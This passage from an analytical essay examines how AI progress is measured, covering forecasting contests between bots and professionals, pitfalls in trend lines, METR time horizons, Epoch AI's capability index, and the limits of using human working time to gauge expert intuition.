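| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.3 to 1.8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | −5.5 to 5.0 | No | No | Yes |

The spring contest is better evidence that the teams are close, even though its gap was larger, because its scores varied less from question to question. In summer the bots could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 points worse to 5 points better.

Whether 3 or 6 points is the right margin depends on what the forecasts are for. If the professionals gave 80 per cent to what happened, a score of −3 means the bots gave it about 78 per cent, and −6 means about 75. A company choosing a supplier might ignore either difference, but a trader who bets on thousands of questions could not. Metaculus set no margin in advance, so it would be unjustified to pick 6 points now because it gives the answer one wants. A contest like the summer one would have needed nearly four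 times as many questions to establish equivalence within 3 points.

### Traps in trend lines

Most trend lines assume that equal steps on the vertical axis mean equal improvements. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this is not true of any measure of AI capability. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but a one-point gain on a benchmark may reflect a large improvement in ability at one part of the scale and a trivial one at another. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but they are much less reliable for judging whether progress is speeding up.

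The research organisation METR rates models by how long people take to do the tasks that the models can complete. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 of these tasks. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A logarithmic axis shows the two steps as the same size, so improvement at the same real rate would look much faster in the first range than in the second.

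The choice of scale also affects how long a linear trend can continue. A Brier score that fell from 0.102 by 0.015 every year would reach zero in less than seven years, but no forecaster can know the future perfectly, so the improvement has to slow before then. Astral Codex Ten reports that the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy in geopolitics, and predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people there. Progress so far cannot show whether they are right, because scores that are about to level off near the human level look much like scores that will pass it.

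Many graphs show only the models that set a record. A record can only improve, and it depends partly on luck, which matters more as more systems take the test. If equally good models' Brier scores varied by luck with a standard deviation of 0.005, the best of ten would beat the average by about 0.008, and the best of a hundred by about 0.013. Testing a hundred models instead of ten would therefore improve the record by about 0.005, a third of the yearly gain in the ForecastBench projection. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026, as Dominus notes. A line through all the leading developers' main models, good and bad, would be less sensitive to luck.

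In METR's November 2026 review of progress at Anthropic, the estimated acceleration depended on which models were counted. With unreleased models included, the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier estimate without those models was 1.7. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could still reflect a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The comparison period matters too. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look like acceleration.

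A saturated benchmark can hide progress or exaggerate it. METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours, twice the estimate for the previous leader two months earlier. But the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours and concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

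Adding harder tasks fixes this, but it can change the trend. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, its estimate of the speed of progress rose sharply. *METR Time Horizons* put it at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. One has to recalculate the old models' results on the new tasks to tell how much of such a change is real.

The contests between bots and professionals show that a straight line through a few points can be badly misleading. The professionals' lead grew overall across the first four contests, and the best-fitting line through those results has the bots falling another 3.5 points behind every quarter. By early 2026 that would have put them about 30 points behind, but they almost drew level. A line through the latest two results would then have put the bots about 7 points ahead in summer, but they were still very slightly behind. Metaculus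 notes that the bots' true level might have been −15 throughout the first four contests, with all the movement due to chance.

### What exactly has improved?

A system can improve through a better-trained model, longer reasoning before answering, or a better scaffold. All three make forecasts more useful, but only gains from a better-trained model can show that its intuition-like inference has improved. Even then, the new training may mainly have taught the model to reason better.

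Metaculus's same-prompt leaderboard keeps the scaffold constant, so it could show that models did better at higher reasoning settings. The prompt also seems to matter. In spring 2026 the older GPT-4.1 scored 6.84 with a prompt optimised by Metaculus, about the same as the 6.47 that GPT-5.2 scored with the ordinary prompt at its standard setting. Each score is uncertain by several points, so their order means little. But anyone who compared the two models without knowing that their prompts differed would have seen no progress.

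Metaculus found from a survey of bot makers in autumn 2025 that scaffolding choices matter much more once everyone uses leading models. But some parts of a scaffold contribute little. Eleven bots in the spring contest used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements, and Metaculus could not distinguish their scores from chance.

Researchers can separate the sources of a gain by testing an old and a new model on the same questions in three ways: with a direct answer, with written reasoning, and inside the same scaffold. Suppose the Brier score falls from 0.130 with the old model to 0.125 with the new one when they answer directly, and from 0.117 to 0.102 in the scaffold. The system has improved by 0.015, but direct answers have improved by only 0.005. The other 0.010 comes from the new model making better use of reasoning and tools.

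No forecasting contest publishes results of this kind for direct answers. Even ForecastBench's no-tools leaderboard includes prompts that invite the model to write notes first. In TasteVal, models improved much more slowly at predicting experiments than at running a research project, and first guesses may likewise be improving much more slowly than finished forecasts.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measure became the best-known yardstick of AI progress after *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. Skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. A model then attempts the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve to its results, which one can write as

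chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If *k* is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works, which is usually much less.

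In the 2025 paper, the leading model had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or an eightfold increase each year. Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, had an 80 per cent horizon of about four hours. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's index and estimated 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available in late 2026.

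A claim that time horizons are doubling quickly is better supported than a claim that a model's horizon has reached a working day. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent.

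Forecasts on this scale can also exceed what the test can measure. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Two months later Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. That was probably right, but from May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the test could no longer have confirmed or refuted the forecast.

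METR's November update to the test, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that progress on some abilities remained exponential, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

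This weakness could have gone unnoticed in the original tasks, because a program can mark all of them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's statement that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". A rising horizon on such tasks is good evidence of progress on long, well-defined work. The open-ended tasks are better evidence about judgement, but they have been run only once, so they cannot yet show a trend.

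### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI's index avoids some of these limits because a model's score does not depend on one set of tasks. The index also works when individual benchmarks saturate, provided that harder ones replace them. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores. These scores only compare models with each other on the benchmarks in the index, and do not show how a doctor or an investor would score.

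Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. By that rule, the headline lag of about ten points in Gringras and Salahshoor's study of published papers amounts to a fourfold difference in task length.

Naam mainly argues that neither yardstick describes ordinary work well. In data from inside Google, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of around nine minutes. The figure for OpenAI is about 16 minutes after Naam adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The index's estimates are roughly six and nine hours respectively, or 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. The remaining factor of three or four probably reflects how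 messy real tasks are.

Epoch AI's own staff found something similar in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks from the organisation's daily work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of an employee. The index is still useful for ranking models and for checking whether a study used an outdated one, but a hospital cannot tell from a ten-point rise how much closer a model has come to its specialists.

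### Why working time is a poor measure of intuition

Human working time is a fair measure of how many steps a task takes, but expert intuition largely consists of not needing the steps. The officer in the basement fire took less than a minute to decide to leave. Lee estimates that GPT-4 can do programming tasks that take people about four minutes, so by working time alone, the officer's decision would have been easy for a model from 2023. But the officers in Klein's study had an average of 23 years' experience behind such decisions, and a beginner with a whole afternoon to think might not have reached the same one.

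As a nurse becomes better at recognising infections, she needs less time, so the measure wrongly counts the same judgement as an easier task. METR's method also deliberately leaves out much of what an expert brings by using self-contained tasks, so that people and models start level. METR acknowledges that most real work draws on earlier conversations and tacit knowledge. In Fithian's results, human time barely predicts how hard a task is for AI when the task takes people between about 2 and 30 minutes, and many professional judgements take about that long.

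Redwood Research's version tests models without written steps, which comes closer to measuring their intuition, but it still measures humans by their working time.

Years of practice would make a better scale. Researchers could show new cases for a few seconds each to students and to professionals with one, five and twenty years of experience, and see which group's accuracy a model matches when it answers directly. They could repeat the test each year with new people and new cases. If the model's accuracy rose from the students' level to that of professionals with five years of experience, the gap in intuition would be closing. The scale would work only where experience improves accuracy, as it does for neonatal nurses. Among stock pickers, all the groups would score about the same, so a model that matched the most experienced group would also match the students.
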